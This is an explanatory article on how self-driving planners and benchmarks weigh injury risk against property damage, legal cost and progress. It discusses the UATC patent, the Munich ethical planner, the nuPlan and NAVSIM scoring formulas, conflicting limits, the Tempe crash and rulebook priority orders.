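In *Systems and Methods for Costing Autonomous Vehicle Maneuvers*, Subramanian, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) describe a method in which engineers first state which costs should outrank others, then look for weights that produce this ranking. The patent application was filed in 2020 for Uber's self-driving subsidiary UATC. Each statement is a "relational proposition" that software can test as true or false. One example is that avoiding a collision should take priority over staying in lane and over a smooth ride. A stricter one requires every safety cost to outweigh any combination of secondary costs.

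Finding the weights is a linear programming problem, which means searching for numbers that satisfy a list of inequalities. In an invented example, if the secondary costs can never add up to more than 60 and the smallest collision cost that should count is 0.5 before weighting, the weight on collisions must be above 120. The software tests the cost functions on sample motion plans and can repeat the test after every code change, before every release and whenever a car starts up. If the test fails, the car can disable its self-driving mode.

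The planner then selects a trajectory in two steps. First, it adds up each trajectory's safety costs, which cover collisions, leaving the road and leaving the lane, and keeps the trajectories whose sum is the lowest or within a set range of the lowest. Then it picks the one with the lowest total cost. If the range is zero, comfort and progress only break ties. A wide range means the planner can accept some extra collision risk for a smoother or quicker ride.

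The application puts stopping at stop signs in a group of secondary costs that it describes as having little or no impact on road safety. This is odd, because drivers who ignore stop signs cause crashes. The collision cost should account for the danger if the car detects or predicts the crossing traffic, but a stop sign is most useful when the car can't do either. With a narrow range, this planner would also run a stop sign to stay slightly further from a lane marking. The collision cost depends on how likely the car is to interfere with an object, so the scheme has no separate terms for injury and property damage.

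Google's table gives numbers, so its odd rates of exchange are easy to find. The UATC application gives no complete set of weights, but it requires engineers to write down the trade-offs they intend and provides a test of whether the weights match. The test covers only the sample plans, so a set of weights can pass it and still violate the intended ranking on the road.

### The Munich planner

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have published a planner with its formulas and code. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, build it on five principles:

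| Principle | How the planner applies it |
|---|---|
| Minimise overall risk | Adds the average risk across road users |
| Treat people equally | Adds the average difference in risk between pairs of road users |
| Protect the worst-off | Adds the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely |
| Take account of responsibility | Subtracts part of the risk to people who created the danger |
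| Cap the risk | Rejects trajectories above a maximum acceptable risk if a valid one exists |

The planner first estimates the harm to each person in a possible collision from the change in that person's speed, which depends on the two colliding masses. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, at a relative speed of 10 metres per second, the cyclist's speed changes by 9.4 metres per second and the car's by 0.6. A logistic curve converts this change into a probability of a MAIS3+ injury, with separate curves for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately exclude age and gender from the harm estimate. They also leave out property damage because they think personal injury must clearly come first.

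Risk is the probability of the collision multiplied by this harm. The planner calculates it for each moment of the trajectory and keeps the highest value for each road user. It then sorts the trajectories into four levels: valid, above the maximum acceptable risk, leading to a collision, and physically impossible. It only compares trajectories from the best level available, adding up penalties for risk, discomfort and travel time if some are valid and considering only risk if none are.

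The risk cost is itself a weighted sum:

risk cost = (w₁ × average risk) + (w₂ × average difference) + (w₃ × greatest harm^γ) − (w₁ × responsibility)

The exponent γ keeps the third term from outweighing the others. Harm can be close to 1, while risks are usually tiny because collisions are unlikely. With γ set to 10, a harm of 0.5 contributes about 0.001.

The second and third terms make the planner sensitive to how risk is spread, which a plain average is not. However, the equality term can lead the planner to choose a trajectory that is worse for one person and better for no one. Suppose a trajectory gives the car's passenger a risk of 0.1 per cent and a cyclist a risk of 0.5 per cent. The average is 0.3 and the difference is 0.4, so with equal weights the total is 0.7. If another trajectory gives them both a risk of 0.5 per cent, the average is 0.5 and the difference is 0, so the total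 is 0.5. Other things being equal, the planner chooses the second trajectory because its total is lower, although the cyclist is no safer and the passenger's risk is five times as high.

Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. The problem arises in this formula whenever w₂ is more than half of w₁, because raising the safest road user's risk then reduces the difference term by more than it increases the average term. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their simulations, so their example settings have the problem. Setting w₂ to half of w₁ or less would remove it.

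The responsibility term discounts the risk to people who break traffic rules, such as a pedestrian who deliberately runs out in front of the car, knowing it will stop. It also always applies a small discount to motorised road users, because their mass and speed bring more danger into traffic. Geisslinger and colleagues say that giving this term the same weight as average risk ensures the planner never tries to increase a responsible person's risk for no benefit. But their printed formula subtracts the discount in full, whereas the average divides each person's risk by the number of road users. With four road users, each person's risk has a weight of 0.25 in the average, so a discount of 0.3 would more than cancel it and the formula would favour endangering that person. This is probably a slip, and dividing the discount by the number of road users corrects it. A harder problem, which they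 acknowledge, is that a planner can't tell a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing danger.

The researchers tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from Europe, the United States and China. Some were recordings of real traffic and others were dangerous situations written by hand. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a "standard" planner that ignored risk. For each group of road users, they looked at the 100 highest risks because most of the others were close to zero.

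The ethical planner produced about the same risk for the car as the selfish one did, and much lower risk for others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Geisslinger and colleagues chart the results but don't state how large the reductions were. A later experiment by Tolksdorf and colleagues with "egoistic" and "collective" planners at least suggests that such a trade is possible.

The planner's design partly guarantees this result, because the planner minimises the same estimated risks that the comparison uses. Simulated crashes are a better test, and they showed a smaller advantage. The total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, although few crashes occurred. The researchers left the responsibility principle out of the test because the simulated traffic didn't react to the car.

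Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the maximum acceptable risk to social consensus. In an earlier paper on the ethics of risk, they describe a dispute over who should set these values. Contissa and colleagues propose an "ethical knob" that lets each user choose a setting between altruist and egoist, with a higher insurance premium for egoists. Gogoll and Müller argue that everyone is better off with one mandatory setting. The knob would let passengers choose how much risk to place on pedestrians, who would have no such control.

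### How benchmarks score a trajectory

Most academic planners compete on public benchmarks, whose scoring formulas contain trade-offs of their own. Researchers at Motional, a robotaxi developer, built one of the most widely used. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, describe this benchmark, nuPlan, which simulates driving in four cities and scores each scenario like this:

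score = collisions × drivable area × direction × making progress × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 4 × speed limit + 2 × comfort) / 16

Each part lies between 0 and 1, and 1 is best. The four parts outside the brackets work as constraints, because a zero in any of them makes the whole score zero. A high value for one part inside the brackets can make up for a low value for another.

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a similar benchmark in which other road users follow their recorded paths and don't react to the car. *CodeWAM* (2026), a planner tested on it, gives the formula for four-second plans:

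score = collisions × drivable area × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

Both benchmarks give a score of 0 for an at-fault collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, and 0.5 for one with an object such as a traffic cone. nuPlan also gives 0 for hitting several objects. This scoring ranks people above objects but not above vehicles, so brushing a parked car at walking pace scores the same as killing a pedestrian.

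A collision that isn't the car's fault doesn't lower the collision part of the score. In nuPlan, the car is at fault if it hits something stationary, something ahead of it, or something in the next lane while changing lanes. It isn't at fault if another vehicle hits it from behind or while it is stopped. *nuReasoning* (2026), a newer benchmark, has similar rules, and counts side impacts only if the car is outside the drivable area or straddling lanes. None of these rules depends on whether anyone is hurt.

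Both benchmarks give a planner zero for any scenario in which it hits a person, but they average the scores over many scenarios, so a little more progress across the whole test can offset a collision. A NAVSIM planner that hits someone in one scene out of 100 and is otherwise perfect scores 0.99. A planner that never hits anyone but makes 2.4 per cent less progress in every scene also scores 0.99. *nuPlan-R* (2025) partly addresses this by adding two measures, the share of scenarios with a score above zero and a pass rate for planners that do well on every core measure.

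A scoring formula can also reward caution too much. *CaRL* (2025) points out that a car that doesn't move gets full marks for speed, comfort and time to collision. In nuPlan those parts make up 11 of the 16 points in the brackets, so the benchmark needs a separate part that scores zero for a stuck car. The first version of NAVSIM has no such part, so a stationary car could score 7/12, or 0.58, in a scene where it could safely have driven on.

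The second version of NAVSIM covers more traffic law. According to *SparseDriveV2*, it multiplies the score by two further parts, one for driving in the right direction and one for obeying traffic lights. Running a red light on an empty road therefore scores zero, just like hitting a pedestrian. *PlanWAM* (2026) describes an exception that gives the planner full marks on any part where the human driver in the recording scored zero. Presumably this is meant for cases where breaking a rule is sensible, like crossing a line to pass a parked van. But the exception covers every part of the score, so a planner can also copy a human driver's bad habits without penalty.

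Karnchanachari and colleagues say they tuned nuPlan's weights against recorded human driving. This is a reasonable way to reward planners that drive like people, but it doesn't establish how many dollars of damage an injury is worth. Neither benchmark has a term for injury severity or repair costs, so a high score on either is weak evidence that a planner trades off injury and damage well.

### What becomes of the weights in a learned planner

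An end-to-end network's trade-offs come from its training, and sometimes from a check on its output. It has no line of code that multiplies an injury risk by a price.

In imitation learning, the network trains on recordings of human drivers and learns to copy them, including trade-offs nobody has stated, such as how closely to pass cyclists and how far to exceed the speed limit. If training penalises only distance from the human's path, a half-metre error towards a cyclist counts the same as a half-metre error towards an empty kerb. The recordings also contain few bad outcomes. For example, Motional instructed its drivers to drive safely when it collected the 1,282 hours of driving in the nuPlan dataset.

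nuPlan's own tests showed that how closely a planner resembles a human driver is a poor guide to how safely it drives. UrbanDriver, a network that imitates human drivers, scored 0.90 for closeness to the human's path, while a simple rule-based planner that follows the lane and keeps its distance scored 0.30. In a simulation with traffic that reacted to the planners, UrbanDriver scored 0.67 and the simple planner 0.76. Small errors had taken the network into situations that its training data didn't cover. The simulated traffic used similar rules to the simple planner, which may have helped that planner. A version of UrbanDriver trained only on Las Vegas scored 0.57 there and 0.18 in Singapore, where people drive on the left. The difference between imitating a path and driving safely is a general problem, but these tests date from 2024 or earlier, so they are a weak guide to how well current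 networks drive.

Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to estimate the trade-offs from the same recordings. It searches for a reward function under which the human drivers' choices would have been best, and the planner then uses that function to score new trajectories. Engineers can read the resulting weights, but many different weights may fit the same recordings. In the three-manoeuvre example, a driver who always brakes could be putting any price below $605,000 on an injury.

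Reinforcement learning brings back explicit cost terms, as rewards and penalties during training. The network tries manoeuvres in simulation, and training adjusts it to increase its reward. The weights in the reward function matter as much as they would in an ordinary planner, and mistakes in them can be harder to spot. *CaRL* warns that a network may learn not to drive at all if it receives the full reward for standing still. In nuPlan, the simulated traffic helps prevent this because vehicles that don't react will run into a stationary car.

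Once a network has been trained by reinforcement learning, the reward function is no longer part of the software that drives the car. In an ordinary planner, an engineer could raise the price of injury from $200,000 to $1,000,000 by changing one number. With a trained network, the engineer would normally have to change the reward, retrain the network and test whether its behaviour had changed as intended.

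Many developers therefore put a filter after the network. *CaRL* describes a hybrid in which an older rule-based planner simulates and scores the network's output, then selects the trajectory to drive. Waymo's separate onboard checking layer has a similar role. The four best entries in the first nuPlan competition all combined learned parts with hand-written rules, optimisation or another additional step. In the winning entry, rules generated a handful of trajectories and selected one based on collisions, drivable area, traffic laws and comfort. A network corrected only the later part of the path. Karnchanachari and colleagues concluded that learned planners needed such additional processing to drive well in simulation.

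A filter makes some of the trade-offs explicit again, but it can only choose among the trajectories it receives. Suppose a filter uses the three-manoeuvre table with injury at $1,000,000, and the network never outputs a trajectory that steers into the parked car. The filter will pick crossing the centre line, at $16,300, over braking, at $21,500. No price of injury would make crossing the centre line the lowest-cost option of all three, so someone who assumed the filter had all three to choose from could not work out its price of injury from that choice.

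## Why can limits that are each reasonable be impossible to meet together?

A company could give its cars separate limits on injury, damage and legal cost instead of adding the three up in dollars. Suppose the limits for a single manoeuvre are a 0.5 per cent probability of serious injury, $2,000 of expected damage and $5,000 of expected legal cost. None of these seems extreme, and each limit allows two of the three manoeuvres that were open to the car when the pedestrian stepped into the road. But each manoeuvre breaks one limit, so none of them meets all three.

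| Manoeuvre | Injury (limit 0.5%) | Damage (limit $2,000) | Legal cost (limit $5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 2.0%, over | $500 | $1,000 |
| Steer into a parked car | 0.1% | $9,000, over | $4,000 |
| Cross the centre line | 0.4% | $300 | $12,000, over |

The injury limit allows only the parked car and centre line manoeuvres, the damage limit allows only braking and the centre line, and the legal cost limit allows only braking and the parked car. For any two limits, one manoeuvre meets both, but no manoeuvre meets all three. An engineer who checked the limits only in pairs would therefore miss the conflict.

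Alternating between manoeuvres wouldn't meet all three limits either. To keep the average injury risk over many such emergencies at 0.5 per cent, the car could brake in at most a quarter of them. Under the damage limit, it could hit the parked car in at most two ninths, and under the legal limit, it could cross the line in at most five twelfths. These shares add up to only eight ninths, which leaves one ninth of the emergencies with no permitted manoeuvre.

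Whether a car can meet all the limits together depends on the available manoeuvres as well as on the limits. If the car had been going more slowly, the injury risk from braking might have been below 0.5 per cent, and braking would then have met all three limits.

### Where the conflicts come from

Some conflicts come from physics. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (34 mph) when a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead. To stop in time, the car must brake at v²/(2d) or more, where v is its speed and d is the distance to the pedestrian. Here that is 5.6 metres per second squared (m/s²). Another car is one second behind. If its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², it will hit the first car unless that car brakes at 4.8 m/s² or less, so no rate of braking avoids both collisions.

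Late detection can create a conflict between limits. If the car had detected the same pedestrian at 30 metres, it would have needed to brake at only 3.75 m/s², and any rate between that and 4.8 m/s² would have been safe for everyone. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya, 2026) describes a similar conflict, in which a fast-moving car that detects a pedestrian late can't both stay within a limit on acceleration and keep a safe distance.

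Limits can also conflict because different people set them. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (Wu and Lyu, 2026) gives the example of a car that must yield to an ambulance, never cross a double yellow line and keep a minimum distance from obstacles. If the lane is narrow or partly blocked, the car may be unable to do all three. In a company, the legal team might insist on the rule about the line and the safety team on the minimum distance, and each could test its own rule for months without testing it against the other's.

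Limits can also conflict because they use different risk measures. In the earlier example of a car that can keep its course or move over, keeping course had a worst case of 100 and moving over had an average cost of 0.2. If one team caps the worst case at 50 and another caps the average at 0.15, keeping course fails the first limit and moving over fails the second. The thresholds can matter as much as the measures. In the worked example in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, two trajectories have no collision risk by any measure, and the choice between them depends on the threshold for leaving the lane.

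Finally, some limits apply to a manoeuvre and others to a whole fleet. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that official criteria for acceptable risk come in several forms, such as deaths per year, severe accidents per year or a general requirement that the technology reduce risk overall. These are all hard to compare with the risk of a particular system.

Suppose a regulator allows one serious injury per 10 million miles, and a fleet faces the pedestrian emergency once every 10,000 miles, or 1,000 times in 10 million miles. If each manoeuvre just meets the 0.5 per cent limit, the fleet will injure five people, five times the permitted number. To meet the regulator's limit, the fleet would need to average a 0.1 per cent risk per emergency. Only steering into the parked car carries a risk that low, and it breaks the damage limit every time.

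### Choosing a maximum acceptable risk

The Munich planner applies an explicit limit, the maximum acceptable risk, to each trajectory. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed this limit and staying behind would not, the car must stay behind. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that governments already set such limits indirectly. When they set a speed limit, for example, they accept some risk in return for faster traffic.

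Geisslinger and colleagues suggest the current safety level of human drivers as a first indication of the right value, but argue that self-driving cars must be significantly safer than this before people will widely accept them. *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023), also from Munich, turns this idea into a risk-benefit analysis like those regulators use for medicines. It considers the risks of other types of mobility, allows for ethical and psychological effects on acceptance, and uses the result as a threshold in the planner. Lower thresholds reduced risk in 2,000 simulated scenarios.

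A human benchmark is hard to turn into a threshold for one trajectory. At 30 mph, 10 million miles takes 1.2 billion seconds, or 300 million trajectories of four seconds each. If the target is one serious injury in that distance, dividing the risk equally would allow each trajectory a risk of 1 in 300 million. But most of the risk in driving comes in a few dangerous moments. With this threshold, a car would often find no acceptable trajectory at a busy junction. If the threshold were much looser, the car could exceed the human injury rate in ordinary traffic. To choose a value in between, developers need to know how often the dangerous moments occur.

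The way the planner combines risks also affects how strict the threshold is. For the car itself, it combines the risks of collision with different road users:

combined risk = 1 − (1 − R₁) × (1 − R₂) × …

Two risks of 0.3 per cent combine to about 0.6 per cent and would exceed a threshold of 0.5 per cent, although each is below it. The planner counts only the risk of a collision with the car for other road users, because it has less information about the other dangers they face. The same threshold is therefore stricter for the car's passengers than for a cyclist riding among several vehicles.

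### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV running software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, with an operator in the driver's seat. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph, but never identified her as a pedestrian.

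The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, describes what the software did in those seconds. It classified her at various times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly discarded the evidence that she was crossing. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, it calculated that she was fully in the car's path and that it could no longer steer around her.

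Uber had limited the car's braking to 7 m/s² and its jerk to 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). If preventing a collision required more than this, the software treated the situation as an emergency and held back any planned braking for one second. During this "action suppression", the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB it had added the delay because false alarms could cause the car to make extreme manoeuvres unnecessarily.

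After the one-second delay, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound a warning and begin to slow gradually, but would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe. In Tempe, the delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was still travelling at 40 mph. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

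The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators, weak oversight by Arizona's transport department, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired. It also found that Uber had increased the risk of testing on public roads by ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable.

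By the time the car recognised the danger, its software could not both avoid the collision and respect its limits on braking. The NTSB did not describe the crash as a conflict between two design limits, but its figures support that inference. The speeds in its timeline put the car about 22 metres from the point of impact at that moment. To stop in that distance from 43 mph, the car would have had to brake at 8.4 m/s² from the first instant. Its limit was 7 m/s², and the jerk limit meant it needed 1.4 seconds to reach even that.

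The choice of fallback then made the outcome worse. The software considered whether braking would prevent the collision, but didn't count a slower collision as a benefit. By a rough calculation, the car would have hit her at about 35 mph if it had started braking at 1.2 seconds within its existing limits, or about 23 mph with the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later. This ignores any delay in the brakes and assumes that she would have been in the same place. In the British crash records, the death rate in the speed band that includes 39 mph was about 12 times the rate in the band that includes 23 mph.

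Uber had some reason to worry about unnecessary braking. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB doesn't say how many of these followed a false alarm.

Uber's software also conflicted with the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever the car drove itself. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module could not prioritise commands if both systems sent them. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system takes priority. It also removed the one-second delay and allowed the car to brake hard to make a crash less severe.

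Uber reported no increase in false alarms after these changes, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. It also ran the recorded sensor data through its newer software, which identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the actual impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. With that much warning, the car could have stopped in time even under the old limits, which allowed it to stop from 45 mph in about 42 metres, the distance it would cover in 2.1 seconds at that speed.

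### Stopping, or bending a limit

If a planner treats every limit as a hard constraint and no trajectory meets them all, its search returns no solution. The car then needs a fallback, usually stopping. In the three-manoeuvre example, that means braking in lane, which has the highest injury risk.

Stopping can also be unsafe because the car may block other people. Wu and Lyu cite news reports of robotaxis obstructing ambulances in San Francisco in 2023 and in Austin in March 2026, but they present no evidence that conflicting limits caused these obstructions.

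The alternative is slack, which lets the planner exceed a limit by an amount that it tries to keep small:

cost ≤ limit + slack

The planner then minimises the total slack. To add percentages and dollars, it first has to put them on one scale, and an obvious way is to divide each excess by its limit. Braking exceeds the injury limit by 1.5 percentage points, which is 3 times the limit. The excess is 3.5 times the damage limit for hitting the parked car and 1.4 times the legal-cost limit for crossing the centre line. If the planner weights all three limits equally, it crosses the centre line.

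This way of measuring the excess sets exchange rates between injury, damage and legal cost that nobody has chosen, even though it looks neutral. A 0.5 per cent risk of injury counts the same as $2,000 of damage or $5,000 of legal cost. An injury therefore counts the same as $400,000 of damage or $1 million of legal cost, and a dollar of damage counts the same as $2.50 of legal cost. Other ways of measuring the excess lead to other choices.

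| What the planner minimises | Brake | Parked car | Centre line | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess divided by limit | 3 | 3.5 | 1.4 | Centre line |
| The same, with an injury limit of 0.9% | 1.2 | 3.5 | 1.4 | Brake |
| Excess in dollars, at $200,000 per injury | $3,000 | $7,000 | $7,000 | Brake |
| Injury risk only | 2.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% | Parked car |

The change in the second row is especially awkward because raising the injury limit from 0.5 to 0.9 per cent alters the choice without making any more manoeuvres acceptable. Dividing by a larger limit makes the same injury risk count for less. In the third row, a price of $1 million per injury would raise the figure for braking to $15,000 and leave the other two tied. The last row is close to what the Munich planner does when no trajectory is valid.

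### Using slack in two stages

Wu and Lyu propose a planner that first finds the least slack it needs and then evaluates the consequences of using it in different ways. They write the limits in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "always stay at least two metres from the pedestrian". Each requirement has a score that is positive if the trajectory meets it and negative if it doesn't. The size of the score shows by how much the trajectory meets or misses the requirement.

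Engineers divide the requirements into negotiable and non-negotiable ones. The planner first finds the smallest total amount by which it must relax the negotiable requirements to make a trajectory possible. If that amount is zero, the requirements do not conflict. The planner then searches for trajectories on which no road user's risk can be reduced without increasing someone else's, and it may relax the negotiable requirements slightly more than the minimum to find them. Each road user's risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by its severity and by a factor for that person's vulnerability.

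Wu and Lyu tested this in two simulated scenes, with the car planning two seconds ahead. In one, the car is waiting at a red light when an out-of-control vehicle approaches from behind. It can escape only into an emergency lane, which traffic rules forbid it to use. With the first stage alone, the car turns slightly and barely enters the lane, because that breaks the rule as little as possible. With both stages, it accelerates and moves further into the lane to get out of the way, which is a larger violation but safer.

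In the other scene, a pedestrian steps out in front of the car while an ambulance approaches from behind, and parked vehicles leave no room to pull over. The two-stage planner slows smoothly and turns gently left. Wu and Lyu compare this with three worse trajectories, including an abrupt stop that makes a collision with the ambulance more likely.

Both results are qualitative. Wu and Lyu give no collision rates and don't compare their method with other planners over many scenes. Their risk scores are also hard to compare between road users, because severity depends on the masses of both parties. At the same relative speed and probability of collision, the ambulance's score is nearly six times the pedestrian's, even after the adjustment for vulnerability. This isn't a problem for the search, because it never adds different people's risks together.

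That also means it can't always narrow the choice to one manoeuvre. None of the three manoeuvres in the table beats another on every cost, so if the slack allowance were large enough, all three would pass the second stage. Wu and Lyu's planner then picks the option closest to what an ordinary controller would have done, so a rule that doesn't consider injury makes the trade-off between people.

### Penalties that grow during training

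Instead of minimising slack directly, a planner can multiply each excess by a penalty and add it to the other costs. Engineers may fix the penalty in advance, or let the software adjust it as a multiplier:

new multiplier = old multiplier + step size × (cost − limit)

The multiplier may not fall below zero. If a policy breaks a limit, the multiplier for that limit rises until breaking it is no longer worthwhile. If the limits are compatible, the multipliers can converge, but if no policy can meet them all, some multipliers keep growing. In the three-manoeuvre example, the software would raise the multiplier for injury until the penalty for braking made it switch to another manoeuvre, which would push up the multiplier for damage or legal cost. This cycle would never end, because no mixture of the three manoeuvres meets all the limits, even on average.

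Andrews and colleagues warn that limits that cannot all be met can make training a neural network unstable. They study the augmented Lagrangian, a standard method that combines multipliers with a penalty on the square of the amount by which each limit is exceeded. Earlier work had shown that when limits conflict, this method approaches the nearest solvable problem, in which the limits are moved as little as possible overall. Andrews and colleagues give the important limits a much larger penalty than the lesser ones. They prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, the result meets the important limits exactly, then breaks the lesser ones as little as possible, and only then imitates the training data.

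To test this, they trained a small neural network to drive a simulated toy car around an oval track. A pedestrian could appear on a crosswalk at any moment and stay visible for three seconds. The network learned from 1,000 recorded drives by an "expert" controller, which braked at a random strength between 2 and 3 units and didn't always keep a safe distance. The less important limit capped total acceleration, including braking, at 2.5 units. The more important limit required the car to brake at v²/(2d) or harder whenever it could see a pedestrian. Each trained network then drove 2,000 test runs.

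| Driver | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Expert controller | 18% |
| Network with the acceleration limit only | 31% |
| Network with both limits, treated equally | 14% |
| Network with the pedestrian limit given priority | 0% |

With only the acceleration limit, which looks like a safety measure, the network hit more pedestrians than the expert it had copied, because it could not brake hard enough. Treating the two limits equally produced a compromise that fully met neither. Treating the three excesses equally similarly leads to a manoeuvre that perhaps nobody would have picked.

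Prioritizing limits is harder on a real road than the experiment suggests. The simulation has no car behind, so braking harder than the acceleration limit allows can't injure anyone. The proof also requires that the car can meet the pedestrian limit when no other limit applies, which isn't true if someone steps out too close for the car to brake in time. The mathematics assumes a simpler type of problem than training a neural network, but the results did follow the pattern it predicts.

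### One budget for each cost

A single limit on total cost can hide which kind of cost makes the limit hard to meet. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) tested separate limits in Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark in which simulated robots earn rewards for a task and incur costs for unsafe behaviour. In one task, a car-like robot has to reach a series of goals and incurs costs for entering hazardous areas, touching vases and setting vases in motion. The benchmark normally combines these costs into one number, but the researchers gave each its own budget and multiplier. The results are averages over five training runs.

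| Budgets for hazards, contact and moving vases | Reward | Hazards | Contact | Moving vases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | −0.33 | 2.66 | 0.34 | 1.67 |
| 25, 0, 0 | 2.36 | 5.89 | 0.29 | 1.52 |
| 0, 0, 25 | 6.58 | 2.36 | 0.87 | 5.16 |
| 25, 0, 25 | 13.30 | 12.57 | 0.98 | 6.76 |
| 15, 15, 15 | 14.15 | 6.55 | 0.82 | 5.92 |

With all three budgets set to zero, the robot achieved almost nothing and still exceeded every budget. This shows that a strict limit in training doesn't guarantee strict behaviour afterwards. It doesn't prove that the budgets were impossible to meet, because a robot that stood still would presumably have stayed close to zero on all three.

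The budgets also interact. Loosening the one for hazards raised the reward by 2.7, and loosening the one for moving vases raised it by 6.9. Loosening both raised it by 13.6, more than the two separate gains combined, though five training runs leave a good deal of uncertainty. Someone who loosened one budget at a time would underestimate how much the two together reduced the reward. With a budget of 15 for each cost, the robot earned a reward of 14.15 at a total cost of 12.45, compared with a reward of 12.5 at a cost of 17.2 for the version with a single limit.

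Moghimi and Ávila Pires also compared limits on the average cost with limits on the excess, in an easier version of the task with a single budget of 25. When they limited the average, it was 24.4, but the robot went over budget in 36 per cent of its runs, and those runs had an average cost of 46. When they penalised only the excess, the robot went over budget in 9 per cent of runs, which had an average cost of 31, and the reward was only 2 per cent lower.

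This is a small-scale example of the difference between a limit for a fleet and a limit for a manoeuvre. The small loss of reward is encouraging, but it comes from a robot among vases, and nobody has shown that a robotaxi could make the same change with so little loss.

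## What happens when injury is given strict priority?

A planner that can't meet every limit can rank the costs in order of priority. A lower-ranked cost then affects the choice only between options that tie on every higher-ranked cost. Mathematicians call this order lexicographic because dictionaries sort words the same way, using the second letter only to order words that share the first.

If the car in the three-manoeuvre emergency ranks injury first, the planner steers into the parked car, because that manoeuvre has the lowest probability of serious injury, 0.1 per cent. The $13,000 bill does not affect the choice, and a $13 million bill would not either. Nobody has to assign a dollar value to an injury. The order in which the planner ranks damage and legal cost does not matter here, because no two manoeuvres have the same probability of serious injury.

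A threshold for injury risk creates ties between options. If the planner ranks options only by how far their injury risk exceeds 0.5 per cent, braking exceeds it by 1.5 percentage points, while hitting the parked car and crossing the centre line tie at zero. The planner then uses the next cost in the order to choose between those two.

| Priority order | Choice | Deciding cost |
|---|---|---|
| Injury, then anything else | Parked car | Injury, 0.1% against 0.4% and 2.0% |
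| Injury above 0.5%, then damage | Centre line | Damage, $300 against $9,000 |
| Injury above 0.5%, then legal cost | Parked car | Legal cost, $4,000 against $12,000 |
| Injury above 0.5%, then damage above $10,000, then legal cost | Parked car | Legal cost, $4,000 against $12,000 |

Injury comes first in every row, but the probability of a serious injury differs by a factor of four depending on whether property damage or legal cost comes second. Someone who knew only that the company "puts injury first" could not predict which of the two manoeuvres its cars would choose.

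A priority order also determines what the car does when no manoeuvre meets every limit. If the earlier limits of $2,000 for damage and $5,000 for legal cost are added as thresholds, the car crosses the centre line when damage ranks second and hits the parked car when legal cost ranks second.

### Rulebooks

In 2019, Censi and colleagues proposed a more flexible kind of ranking called the rulebook. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* describes their rulebook as a set of rules and a ranking of those rules. Each rule has a measure of violation that is zero when the car complies and rises as the violation gets worse. A rule can be a traffic law or a preference such as comfort.

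Each rule can have its own unit. A collision rule might measure the kinetic energy the car transfers to whatever it hits, and a lane rule might measure metres outside the lane. The planner never adds joules to metres, so it needs no exchange rate between them.

Any two rules can be related in one of three ways. One may outrank the other, as avoiding collisions outranks using turn signals correctly. They may have equal rank, like staying on the drivable surface and respecting the direction of the lane. Or they may be incomparable, as in the paper's example of property safety and animal safety.

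Under a rulebook, one manoeuvre is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranking rule. Suppose the top rule penalises injury risk above 0.5 per cent, and damage and legal cost sit below it with no ranking between them. Braking is worse than both other manoeuvres because its injury risk exceeds the threshold. Steering towards the parked car does worse on damage than crossing the centre line but better on legal cost. Since neither of those rules outranks the other, the rulebook accepts both manoeuvres.

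Under this definition, only a gain on a strictly higher-ranked rule can make up for a loss on another, so a large gain on one rule can't offset a small loss on a rule of equal rank. When two rules of equal rank favor different options, the definition doesn't determine which option is better, just as with incomparable rules, unless engineers combine the two rules with a formula such as a weighted sum.

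Leaving rules unranked is honest when a company or regulator has no good reason to rank them, but the car still has to do something. Engineers can complete the ranking without contradicting any preference already in it. In this emergency, they would put either damage or legal cost second, and that choice would determine the manoeuvre.

Rulebooks guarantee that preferences never run in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Separate pairwise rules can easily produce such a circle, and a planner could then keep replacing one trajectory with another forever.

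### Passing a group of pedestrians

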